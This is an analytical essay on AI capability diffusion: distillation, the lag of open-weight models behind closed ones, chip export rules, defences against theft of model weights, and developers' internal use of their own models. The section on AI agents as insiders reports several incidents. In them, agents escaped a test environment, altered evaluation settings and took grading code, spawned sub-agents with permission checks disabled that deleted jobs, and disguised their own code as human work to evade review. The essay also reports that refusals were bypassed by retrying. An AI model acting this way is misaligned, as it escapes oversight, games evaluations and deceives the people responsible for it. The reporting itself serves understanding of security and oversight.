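Much of a research agent's work is unusually exposed to distillation. A provider can hide a model's reasoning but not its commands, because the customer's harness has to run them. The customer also sees any error messages and what the agent does next. A laboratory that saves these records has thousands of worked examples of how to find a fault in a training run. Alibaba's campaign targeted this kind of material, including long agent tasks, software engineering and the low-level programs that run on chips.

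Long tasks are difficult to learn through distillation. A student model that imitates each step correctly 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. After a mistake, it may face a situation that a better agent would have avoided, so the transcripts contain no example of how to recover. Reinforcement learning can teach it to recover, because the student practises on its own mistakes, but this requires computing power and a large supply of realistic tasks with checkable results.

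Research judgment is probably even harder to copy. It may take weeks to find out whether an idea deserved a large experiment, and a transcript rarely records rejected ideas. High-level planning was also a very small part of what OpenAI's agents produced in August, so even a complete record would contain few examples to learn from. Javaheri and colleagues expect their result to hold for agents that write code, because an agent's intermediate outputs reveal a lot, but neither they nor Libon and colleagues tested agents.

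A laboratory can also use the frontier model directly in its research instead of copying it. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help build its internal infrastructure and its practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and to work on model architecture. Anthropic also says that SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and monitor training runs, and that Zhipu used it to score training data. These are jobs for a research agent, and the laboratory benefits from them even if its own model never learns to do them.

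Anthropic's research safeguard on Fable 5 wouldn't have prevented much of this. Alibaba used 151 million exchanges to distill Opus 4.6 and 4.7. When a laboratory asks Fable for forbidden help in one of Anthropic's apps, it gets an answer from Anthropic's chosen fallback model, Opus 4.8, which is newer than both.

Rivals can't distill a model that its developer doesn't serve to outsiders. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use. A rival has to wait until a capability appears in a model it can query, and then needs time to collect the outputs and train on them.

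## Open-weight models and how far they lag

Anyone Anthropic or OpenAI turns away can download an open-weight model and run research agents on it instead. How long the restrictions delay them depends on how far the best open-weight model lags behind the best closed one. Most estimates of this lag from 2026 are between three and ten months, and much of the variation comes from the choice of test.

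### After the weights are out

The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July, together with a technical report and some of the software behind its training, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Even if Moonshot later found a dangerous ability in K3 and had Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, take the files down, people who already had them could keep using them and pass them on. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore calls the risk from publishing a model with dangerous abilities persistent and irreversible, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

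A model keeps its training to refuse certain requests when its weights are released, but that training can be weak even before anyone tampers with it. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals of hacking tasks by trying again a few times. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that the Chinese company's model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but none of ten tasks in which it had to develop an exploit as an agent. Refusals would do even less to prevent AI research, because a laboratory that trains models can easily retrain one to stop refusing.

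CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers without sending any queries to Z.ai. A laboratory can run research agents the same way, and Z.ai would have no log of their work. Users also publish altered versions of open-weight models. By March, they had made more variants of Alibaba's models than of Google's and Meta's combined, so even a successful recall of the original files would miss many altered copies.

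Downloading a model is free, but running a large one is expensive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, its weights fill 2.8 terabytes, so holding them with some room for working memory would take two servers, each with eight Nvidia B300 chips. Renting a B300 cost $7.19 an hour in late November, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), so 16 would cost about $2,800 a day. That is little more than the $2,400 worth of agents that the median OpenAI researcher used daily in October, and the two servers could run many agents at once. A serious laboratory can afford this, but a hobbyist has to wait for smaller models. *Open-weight models*, a collection of work by the research group Epoch AI, includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within about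 a year.

### Subtracting one date from another

To measure the lag, a researcher picks a test and a score, then counts the time from when a closed model first reached that score to when an open-weight model first did. Using a different test can double the result.

GLM-5.2 is a convenient example because several groups tested it soon after its release on 16 June 2026. The web page *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) estimates its lag by applying this method to an index of difficult tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis. The other estimates come from AISI and CAISI.

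| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Release of the closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 6.1 months |
| AISI, attacks on simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 6.7 months |

All four figures give the age of the closed models that GLM-5.2 had caught up with, not the time until an open model would match the best closed model of that day. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released a week earlier, scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index against GLM-5.2's 51, and nobody could tell in June when an open model would reach 60.

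The measured lag also depends on which score is used for the comparison. Suppose closed models reached 50% on some test in March and 70% in September, and the first open model to pass 50% scored 70% when it came out the following January. The lag is ten months at the 50% mark and four months at the 70% mark. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, uses the longer figure in such cases, so it lists a ten-month gap for Kimi K2.5 on one benchmark even though that model was less than ten months behind the frontier.

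The same analysis found a lag of roughly four to six months on public benchmarks, but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions are not available to developers. A developer can tune its model to a public test, and the questions may end up in the training data by accident. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the same pattern. On a set of competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test made from real software bugs, the scores were 75.3% and 81%. On PortBench, a private test in which the model rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

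Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on private software tasks. A laboratory choosing a research agent should trust the private result more, because the model has never seen the laboratory's own code either.

### Estimates from 2026

Epoch AI has estimated the lag at three to seven months, but its estimates cover different periods and skills. In October 2025, it found that the lag on its general index had averaged three months since January 2023. It put the average for January to May 2026 at four months. A September 2026 test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly gave about seven months, and an October index of hacking skills gave six to seven.

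The four-month figure depends on a generous rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. For each day in the period, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the most recent date when the closed frontier was not significantly better. Because each score has a margin of error, an open model could count as caught up while its estimated score was still lower. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

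Epoch AI gives two reasons why even this estimate of the lag may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, and the index can't include models that closed laboratories haven't released, which are sometimes their best.

CAISI estimated longer lags, putting DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April and GLM-5.2 about six months behind in June. AISI tested both models on hacking alone and put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. So the lag in hacking seems to have shrunk while Epoch AI's general estimate grew slightly. AISI cautioned that its result came before any open model had matched the large jump that closed models made in April.

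Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in mid-July, still trails the newest frontier models. The headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) went too far, but the article reported that K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's ranking of text models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the company's announcement, acknowledges that the model trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at least four months behind, with six as his median guess, and added that more progress now happens in a month than it used to.

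METR's time horizon offers another way to measure the lag. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. If horizons grow at a steady rate, the lag is

lag = d × log₂(closed horizon / open horizon)

where d is the time in which horizons double. If they double every four months and the best open model manages tasks a quarter as long as the best closed model does, the open model is eight months behind. In mid-2025, METR judged DeepSeek's latest models comparable to frontier models from late 2024, which suggests a lag of more than half a year. That estimate is too old to say much about the models of late 2026.

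### Training, replication and kernels

For automated AI research, the most important lag is in research tasks such as training models, reproducing published results and writing kernels. The estimates above measure this lag only indirectly. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, science, software and hacking, and AISI warns against using its hacking results to draw conclusions about other abilities.

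Two benchmarks from early 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 was the leading open reasoning model, tested research work directly. OpenAI's PaperBench tests whether agents can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. R1 scored 6%, compared with 13% for OpenAI's o1 and 21% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is three months older than R1. KernelBench, from researchers at Stanford, counts a kernel as a success only if it is correct and faster than the standard version. On its middle level, R1 succeeded in 36% of tasks and o1 in 24%. On the hardest level, which involves speeding up a whole model, R1 succeeded in 2% and o1 in 12%.

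These models are long obsolete, but the pattern makes sense and may well persist. A short kernel task suits reinforcement learning because a computer can check and time the result within seconds. Reproducing a paper takes hours of work with many chances to go wrong, and the result is much harder to grade. AISI's hacking tests also found a larger lag on longer tasks. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven months behind on simulated networks that require dozens of steps, though AISI considers the network comparison weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

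Coding benchmarks may understate how far open research agents lag. Doubleword's *Prediction*, a company blog post that compares 18 measures, found that the lag on a coding index had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the average lag across all the measures stayed just under five months. PortBench gives reason to doubt that open models are this close on unfamiliar code. A reasonable guess is that open research agents trail by a few months on short jobs with checkable results, and by more than the general estimates on long jobs.

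The behaviour of Chinese laboratories supports this guess. According to Anthropic's September report, Alibaba and SenseTime used Claude for their own research, even though Claude wasn't for sale in China and strong open models were free to download. They probably wouldn't have gone to that trouble if the free models had been as good.

### The leading open models

Chinese companies made all the open models that topped the rankings in the second half of 2026. Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model yet when Moonshot published it in July. *'Better than DeepSeek'* (Franzen, 2026) reported that MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the phone and car maker Xiaomi, took first place among open models on the Artificial Analysis index in September. It scored 46, ahead of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and level with xAI's new Grok 4.7. That score isn't comparable with GLM-5.2's 51 in June, because Artificial Analysis changed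 its scoring in between. In October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led the open models on Epoch AI's hacking index. In November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, now the largest open model, according to *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026).

The lead among open-weight models changes hands often, so governments or American developers who wanted to stop new releases would have to persuade several competing companies in China. Each of those companies could win users by continuing to publish.

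### Whether companies keep publishing

Some companies have already become less open. Meta became known in AI for its open-weight Llama models, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, as available only through an API. Alibaba also released Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an API, though in July it promised to publish the weights of its 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8.

Moonshot has a practical reason to release its model weights. Three days after launching Kimi K3, it had to stop accepting new subscribers because it didn't have enough computing power to serve them. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that releasing the weights let other companies run the model on their own chips, which spread it much further. This reason would weaken if Moonshot had plenty of chips and wanted the hosting revenue for itself.

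If every leading laboratory stopped publishing model weights, the best open model would stay the same while closed models improved, and the lag would grow by a month every month. Models already published would remain available, so an open-weight research agent that is useful today would still be useful, but less competitive.

Governments could also restrict publication. In October, China's commerce ministry proposed requiring its approval before anyone shares frontier AI models abroad. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, think the alarm about this is overblown because the proposal would approve open-source technology automatically. But once the approval system exists, China might use it to block open models if it came to believe they help its rivals.

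American restrictions have so far targeted the use of Chinese models. Brand and Lambert describe a Department of Homeland Security order that keeps DeepSeek and its models out of federal civilian procurement. Feng (2026) reports in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that Kimi K3 also set off an argument in Silicon Valley about banning Chinese open models altogether. A ban would lengthen the lag for American universities and start-ups that obey it, while a laboratory in Beijing could go on using the same files.

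### The November chip rule

Controlling access to computing power is probably the most effective way to influence the lag, because a laboratory needs it both to train an open model and to use one for research. US export controls stop Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips, but these companies could legally rent the same chips in data centres abroad. Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, described Moonshot looking for chips to rent in Europe as late as 6 November.

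The licence requirement that took effect on 19 November is meant to close this route. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said when announcing it that it wanted to align the rules for remote use with those for shipping chips. The requirement depends on where the customer or its parent is headquartered, so a Chinese laboratory shouldn't be able to avoid it by renting in Europe instead of Asia. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer qualifies as an American company. That makes it harder to build the data centres that Chinese customers would rent.

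Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, The Business Times reported, citing people familiar with the company's plans. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but instead released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. One source said that better safeguards against distillation partly caused the delay, and that the chip rule could push the release of GLM-5.5 into 2027.

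Each extra month between releases adds only about half a month to the average lag. Suppose Moonshot were the only company publishing weights, and each new model were four months behind at release. The lag would then grow by a month every month until the next release, so it would average four months plus half the interval between releases.

| Time between releases | Lag on release day | Lag just before the next release | Average lag |
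|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| 12 months | 4 months | 16 months | 10 months |

In this example, doubling the interval between releases adds three months to the average lag. In reality, Xiaomi, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek also release models, which fill some of the gaps between Moonshot's. But the rule applies to all of them, and a lab short of chips would probably also be further behind on release day.

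It is too early to tell how large the effect will be. The forecasts come from anonymous sources, and Moonshot's forecast describes a complete loss of access, which may not happen. The rule covers only data centres that provide "significant" computing power, and the government may grant licences. Chinese laboratories have also become better at working with fewer chips. Moonshot says design changes made its computing for K3 250% more efficient, and Z.ai says GLM-5.4 matches models three or four times its size. If the rule does reduce Moonshot's access to chips, the company will have even fewer for serving customers and more reason to give its weights away.

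Unlike an API block, a chip rule also slows a laboratory that has already downloaded a good research agent, because the agent's experiments need chips. It does not slow American companies' own research.

### The argument over open weights

AISI, which warns about the dangers of open weights, also describes their benefits. A hospital or ministry can run an open model on its own computers without sending data to the developer. It can adapt the model to its own work, and nobody else can change or withdraw its copy afterwards. By contrast, companies that had built Claude Fable 5 into their products lost access to it for 18 days when a government order withdrew it in June. Customers outside the United States need this independence more, because they have no say in what the US government orders.

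Open weights also allow research that an API doesn't. A safety researcher with the weights can look at the model's internal calculations, retrain it in a controlled way, and test whether a safeguard survives. AISI's transparency team relies on such access for some of its work. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims without needing its permission. CAISI, for example, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was weaker at coding than advertised.

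Open models also attract users with their low prices. Xinhua presents Chinese open models as a way for poorer countries to share in AI, and reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over a year. Xinhua is a state news agency promoting Chinese companies, but AISI also found the open models it tested much cheaper at the developers' advertised prices. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

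The main argument against open weights is that their release can't be undone. If a company releases a closed model too early, it can correct the mistake, as Anthropic did when it strengthened Fable 5's safeguards. Publishing the weights removes that option, so the company has to judge the danger before millions of people have tried the model. Developers are bad at this even with closed models, since users regularly find abilities and bypasses that testers missed. The risk also grows with each generation, because the same four-month lag leaves defenders less time to prepare when models improve faster.

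Dean Ball objects to open weights on broader grounds. Krywko quotes him as calling a world dominated by them "a dystopian hellscape". Ball criticised Anthropic's hidden safeguard in June and has since become head of strategic futures at OpenAI. OpenAI sells closed models and would lose business if open weights dominated, though his objection could still be right.

For AI research automation, views on open weights depend on which danger people fear most. Open weights give universities, smaller companies and other countries an agent only months behind the best one on sale, which is a good reason to favour them if the worry is a single company pulling far ahead. People who worry more about careless laboratories have good reason to oppose them, because a developer can't check the safeguards of a laboratory it has never heard of. For those who want to slow AI research everywhere, open weights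 limit what any API restriction can achieve, because once a published model can do a research job well enough, refusing to sell a closed model for that job no longer stops the job from being done.

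## Theft of model weights

A laboratory that can't buy access to the best closed model, and finds open models inadequate, could try to steal the closed model's weights. A stolen copy, like an open-weight model, isn't subject to any of the controls on the API, such as customer checks, classifiers and account bans.

Unlike distillation, theft can also take models that are not for sale. An internal model's weights are stored in a data centre from the day training ends, so a thief could obtain them before customers get access to the model. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic has at least one internal model that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5.

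### What a thief would still need

Stolen weights are useless without chips to run them. Two rented servers can run a model the size of Kimi K3, but a laboratory that wants hundreds of research agents needs many more, plus chips for the experiments those agents set up. A criminal gang would probably have to sell the weights to someone who owns a data centre.

The thief also needs software to run the model, because the stolen file contains only the weights. This software specifies the calculations to do with the weights, splits the work among chips and keeps the model fast. The developer may have written its version for chips the thief doesn't have. An amateur might never get the model to run, but engineers who have built a large model of their own could probably write a replacement, and they would already have a harness, the software that lets a model work as an agent.

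A stolen copy also goes out of date. A copy of Fable 5 stolen at its launch in June would have been two versions behind by mid-November. The thief could train it further, which no API customer can do, but would need to know how Anthropic gets its improvements to keep up. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the American research institute RAND, explains why this know-how is a separate target. It is scattered across code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads, and a spy can pick up some of it from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A developer could therefore lose its methods even if its weights were fully protected.

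A government with a capable national laboratory would already have the chips and engineers needed to use a stolen model. If the best open-weight model is six months behind the frontier, a laboratory that steals a frontier model today gets about six months' use of it before everyone else can download something as good. Those months matter more if research agents are speeding up AI development, because the thief can use the stolen agent to build its next model.

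### RAND's five security levels

An earlier RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, introduced the scale that most discussions of weight security now use. The scale defines each security level (SL) by the strongest attacker that a developer at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
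| SL3 | Organised crime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state intelligence services |
| SL5 | The same services' top-priority operations |

To work out what each level requires, the researchers identified 38 kinds of attack and estimated how feasible each was for each class of attacker. This account comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

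The difference between SL4 and SL5 is how badly the attacker wants the weights. A developer at SL4 can expect to withstand the effort that an intelligence service puts into an ordinary target. If the service's government decides that a particular model matters more than almost anything else, it can assign more people and money, and use techniques it has kept in reserve. A research agent that greatly accelerated AI development would be an obvious candidate. A developer could therefore become less safe without changing its defences, because its model had become more worth stealing.

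*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of detailed requirements from May 2026, describes the SL5 attacker as having expertise years ahead of anything publicly known. In 2024 RAND thought that no developer could yet reach SL5, and that developers would need help from national security agencies to do so. Some of the people who developed the scale have since proposed a national "sprint" towards SL5 in an essay for the Institute for Progress.

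### Where the developers stand

Anthropic calls its current protections ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), a level on the company's own scale that doesn't correspond to RAND's SL3. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) reviews the company's latest account of its weight security. Anthropic aims to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but it doesn't claim to stop sophisticated insiders or states that attack through previously unknown software flaws.

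On RAND's scale, that is roughly SL3 against outsiders and less than that against insiders. In May 2025, the month it first put ASL-3 into effect, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders or by employees whom a foreign state has compromised, the people best placed to take the weights.

In the June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged that a highly sophisticated, well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a "significant chance" of reaching Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It added that it didn't think such states were making this a priority, or that the risk was higher than for other models then on general sale. The statement concerns biological weapons, but stolen weights would also give the thief a research agent that none of Anthropic's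 safeguards could restrict.

Anthropic's August report also says that no frontier developer can currently keep out the most capable states and insiders. This is partly guesswork about OpenAI and Google, since Anthropic can't inspect their defences. But Anthropic is also admitting this about itself, and the claim fits RAND's doubts about SL5. It would be surprising if a competitor had quietly reached SL5 by now.

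It is harder to check whether Anthropic achieves even what it claims. The report lists ten security controls, but the public version blacks out the caveats on six of them without identifying which six, according to ai.rud.is. The redactions are sensible because the caveats would help a thief, but outsiders must therefore take the company's word. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request an outside review of the report but had not done so.

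The most specific outside criticism concerns the cloud companies, because Anthropic's models run on computers that belong to Amazon, Google and others. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online critique, argues that corporate espionage teams at Amazon or Google could extract Claude's weights without much difficulty, though at great risk to their business and reputation. It concludes that Anthropic is breaking its own policy, which promises protection from corporate spies. Anthropic says its protections do cover partners' employees who have physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. Nobody outside these companies can settle this. Amazon has a strong reason not to steal the weights, since it has invested billions in Anthropic, but that investment wouldn't deter a foreign spy who worked at Amazon.

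In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as updated on 19 October, Anthropic aims to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. The roadmap also says that AI could plausibly automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. If both dates hold, Anthropic will have the AI that attackers would most want to steal some months before it finishes strengthening its defences. Anthropic's current aim is to be "highly protected against most attackers", but it says it can't promise a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

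### Fewer copies, encryption and slow connections

The simplest defence is to let fewer people and machines hold the weights. Every copy must be guarded, and a spy could bribe, threaten or impersonate any employee who can read the file. *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research group FAR.AI, mentions that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops. Requiring two people to approve any access also helps, because a thief then has to corrupt or deceive both.

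A developer that sells its model widely can't keep every copy of the weights in one place. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists Claude models on Anthropic's own service and on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, with versions for national security customers on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Each of these platforms needs the weights nearby to answer requests quickly. A model kept for internal use can stay in far fewer places, which makes it easier to protect in this respect.

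Encryption partly protects model weights from theft. A developer can easily encrypt the weights while they are stored on a disk or sent over a network, so that a stolen disk is useless without the key. But the machine has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and someone who controls the machine could copy them then. Encryption in use, also called confidential computing, reduces this risk. It keeps the weights encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the hardware, which gets the key only after proving that it is running approved software. A cloud administrator who copied the machine's memory would get only encrypted data. The developer still has to trust the chip's maker and whoever approves the software.

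The other main defence exploits the size of the file. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The time it takes to send that much data depends on the speed of the outgoing connection:

| Outgoing speed | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
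| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

If the security team takes a day to notice and investigate an alarm, a thief with the fastest connection will have finished copying the file long before then. A thief with the slowest connection will have sent about 1% of it, and a partial copy is of little use. At one megabit per second, someone who began copying Fable 5 on the day of its release would have finished on 10 September, nine days after Anthropic replaced it with Fable 5.1.

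Developers can limit outgoing connections to slow speeds because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. At about four bytes of text per token, machines that generate 100,000 tokens a second for customers need to send only 3.2 megabits per second. A thief using that entire connection would still need 29 days to copy a terabyte of weights, and customers would notice that they had stopped receiving answers. Anthropic included limits on outgoing data in its first ASL-3 measures in May 2025, alongside two-person authorisation and controls on the software that employees' computers may run.

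Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve all the times in the table, usually with some loss of quality. The arithmetic also assumes that the limit covers every way out. Developers have to move weights quickly, for example to open a new data centre, and that fast route needs its own guards. A network limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the file out, since a terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. In October Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres to its roadmap because it is building more of its own.

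The strictest of these defences is an isolated network with no outside connection. In May Anthropic doubted that this was feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much productivity its researchers would lose. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but had put little work into the matching physical security. The productivity loss could be large, because researchers constantly download software, consult colleagues and move data, and a company racing its competitors will be reluctant to give that up.

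### Leaks so far

No developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights. The weights of lesser models have leaked. In 2023 Meta shared its first Llama model with approved researchers, and somebody posted the files online within about a week. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its older models. Both leaks came through people the developer had given the weights to, not through hacking.

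The closest recent case at a leading developer involved access to models rather than theft of their weights. ai.rud.is reports that in April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key to its API. The key worked for about two weeks and gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from almost everyone. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it and found that nobody had reached the weights.

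The distillation campaigns are indirect evidence that Chinese companies don't have the weights of the leading American models. A company that could run Claude on its own servers would have little reason to use thousands of false accounts. The evidence is weaker for the Chinese government, which might have a model's weights and keep them from commercial laboratories.

A successful theft could also stay secret for a long time. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice the theft. A spy agency that stole weights would have strong reason to keep quiet, and a victim company about to sell shares or win a government contract would have some reason to as well. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of policy proposals from June, would treat the unauthorised removal of weights as a critical safety incident. Such a reporting rule would make the public record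 more informative, but only about thefts that the victims detect.

The record so far may be a poor guide to the next few years. Anthropic's August report gives three reasons to expect theft to become harder to prevent. First, developers keep adding computers at providers whose security varies. Second, models are improving faster than defences. Third, access restrictions make theft more attractive, because stricter customer verification, more logging and blocks on distillation make it harder to use a frontier model without safeguards in other ways. A government that closes the API to a foreign laboratory should therefore expect more attempts to steal the weights and strengthen security at the same time. The order of 12 June closed the API but did not strengthen security.

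### AI agents as insiders

A research agent needs much of the access that a human researcher has, so it can do some of the damage that a human insider can. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, five of its agents then ran commands on the company's own research computers on 19 July, where they changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. They did not take weights, and nobody had told them to take the code. But an intruder who could run commands on those computers would be much closer to the weights than one outside the company, and the agents reached that position without help from a spy.

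An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Automated monitoring didn't cover any of these agents, and Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone, according to ai.rud.is. Copying would have been harder to notice, because nothing would have gone missing.

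Anthropic argues that it would probably notice a model trying to copy itself out of the company, and would limit the harm if one did. Mowshowitz isn't convinced that this will hold for future models. He points out that Claude had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs, and that Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. In three incidents, the models got into real companies' systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents to a misconfiguration in an outside contractor's test environment. The people who set up the tests believed the models were cut off from the internet, and mistakes of this kind can also help someone steal model weights.

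Limits on outgoing data work against agents as well as people, because an agent needs just as long as a person to send a terabyte. Rules that require a second person's approval are less reliable. For example, during internal use before release, Mythos 5 tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review. Anthropic wants central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027, and plans to have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by employees and other AI.

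## The developer's own use of its best model

Anthropic and OpenAI own their best models, so they can run them without an API account, a download or a stolen file. Governance researchers use the term internal deployment for a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. Restrictions on customers don't affect internal deployment, so they fail the fourth test for a chokepoint, which is whether the restrictions bind the gatekeepers.

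An Anthropic researcher can ask an agent to fix a crashed training run without passing customer verification, and that agent may be better than any on sale. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that AI companies have internal models stronger than the public ones and run them with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users get. The gap is real, though the 10,000 figure comes from a social media post and is surely very rough.

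Turning customers away could even speed up a developer's own research, because the chips that would have served them can run internal agents and experiments instead. The lost revenue would eventually mean fewer chips, but Anthropic could absorb the loss for a while. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's prospectus, reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October.

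If the goal is only to slow rivals, there is no reason to restrict the developer's own use of its model. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in June an Anthropic spokesperson defended the research safeguard on Fable 5 partly as a way to slow rivals, saying it kept adversaries from using Claude to erode the American lead in chips and the software that runs them.

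### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on how much internal agents speed up research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

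METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's general index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking other evidence into account, METR estimated that progress had become "around twice" as fast, and said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

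Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations for that lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The index also covers only well-specified tasks, and nobody knows how well progress on those carries over to messier work.

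METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would still be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI help. Agents could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on their own, though researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

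Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of each researcher, according to Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment. A model's capability depends on its algorithms and its training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises her guess to about ten times because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster.

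Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure. But a METR researcher got a much lower number in July from Anthropic's statement that it was merging eight times as much code per day. METR (2026) published the calculation, which assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half:

speed-up = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

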